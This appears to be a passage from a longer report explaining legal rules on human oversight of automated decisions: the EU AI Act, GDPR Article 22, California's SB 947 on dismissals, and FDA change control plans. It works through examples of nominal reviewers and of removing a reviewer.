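Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use (Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must keep logs for at least six months (INNOQ's summary, *Article 26*). A company could comply with these logging duties and still have no written reason for removing a reviewer.

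The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The provider, which develops the system, can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

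The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

A nominal reviewer clearly falls short in some cases. Suppose a bank's AI system recommends which loans to refuse, and a clerk confirms the refusals but needs a manager's permission to overturn one. If the clerk is the bank's only overseer, the bank hasn't assigned oversight to somebody with the necessary authority. A clerk with no training in how the system fails would also fall short. IAPP reports that companies often assume an organisation chart is enough to prove oversight.

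It is harder to say whether a trained clerk with full authority who approves everything satisfies the law. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. It requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, but a clerk can be aware of it and still give in to it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement for "effective" oversight. Planting errors and measuring how many the clerk catches would give a bank much better evidence than a signed job description would.

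The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception in Article 14 is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police, border or asylum work where it would be disproportionate. A colleague who only signs off on the first person's verdict hasn't verified the match separately. The rule doesn't require separate evidence, though, so both people may examine the same blurred image.

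For other high-risk systems, a deployer may be able to stop approving individual outputs if people can still monitor the system, override it and shut it down. The deployer must first check the provider's instructions, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. If the instructions require human approval, ending it is a breach even if the reviewer caught few or no errors.

A removal may also bring an older system under the Act. The duties cover systems already in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Removing a built-in approval step from the software may well count as a significant change, while assigning fewer staff to the same screen is less likely to. A dated removal record would help show which change happened and when.

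Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes that this assessment must describe the human oversight and be updated when things change. A public agency that removes a reviewer would therefore have to revise its assessment.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

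Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the refusal of an online loan application. Article 22 doesn't cover most supplier payments because the supplier is a company.

Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So a lender may be allowed to stop having people review applications before a decision, but it still needs somebody who can reconsider a refusal.

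Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company can't escape Article 22 through token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Having an employee at the lender who follows the score nearly every time therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22.

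The 2026 changes to the AI Act did not affect Article 22. However, the European Commission proposed rewording that article in a separate bill in November 2025, so a company planning a removal should check which version is in force.

### California's law on dismissals

California passed a narrower law, SB 947, in September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the person can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

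A manager who clicks "approve" without looking at anything has not corroborated the system's output, and the employer would have trouble defending that approval in court. Once someone shows that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove that it either didn't primarily rely on the system or followed the rules. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, which would be false here. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

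The law requires less independence than its author originally wanted. *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, described a requirement for "independent verification". A later analysis for the California Legislature covers a version that required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The office's release on the final bill, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, mentions only "verification", and the enacted text lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output.

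Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker who seems to pack too few boxes, but the worker's scanner has been failing to register some of them. A manager checks the recommendation against the scanner data and finds that they match. This is a real review and may well satisfy the law, but it could not have found the error because it relied on the same faulty data. The manager could have found it by counting the boxes or interviewing a colleague, which the law allows but doesn't require.

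### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device in advance, under a plan that resembles a removal record written beforehand. Manufacturers often need new authorisation before they significantly change a device, which is awkward for software that they retrain regularly. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI software recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

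A maker of mammogram software might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the update only if it finds at least as many cancers as the current version in a fixed set of test images. The payments company could treat routine upgrades of M the same way, agreeing on the test and the passing score beforehand. An upgrade that failed the test, or a change the plan didn't mention, would need a new decision.

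Such a plan would be poorly suited to removing a radiologist. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and helping a radiologist read a scan is a different use from reading it alone. The plan also binds only the manufacturer. If a hospital's radiologists start accepting every result without looking, the manufacturer can still comply with its plan, even though its evidence of safety came from radiologists who read the scans.
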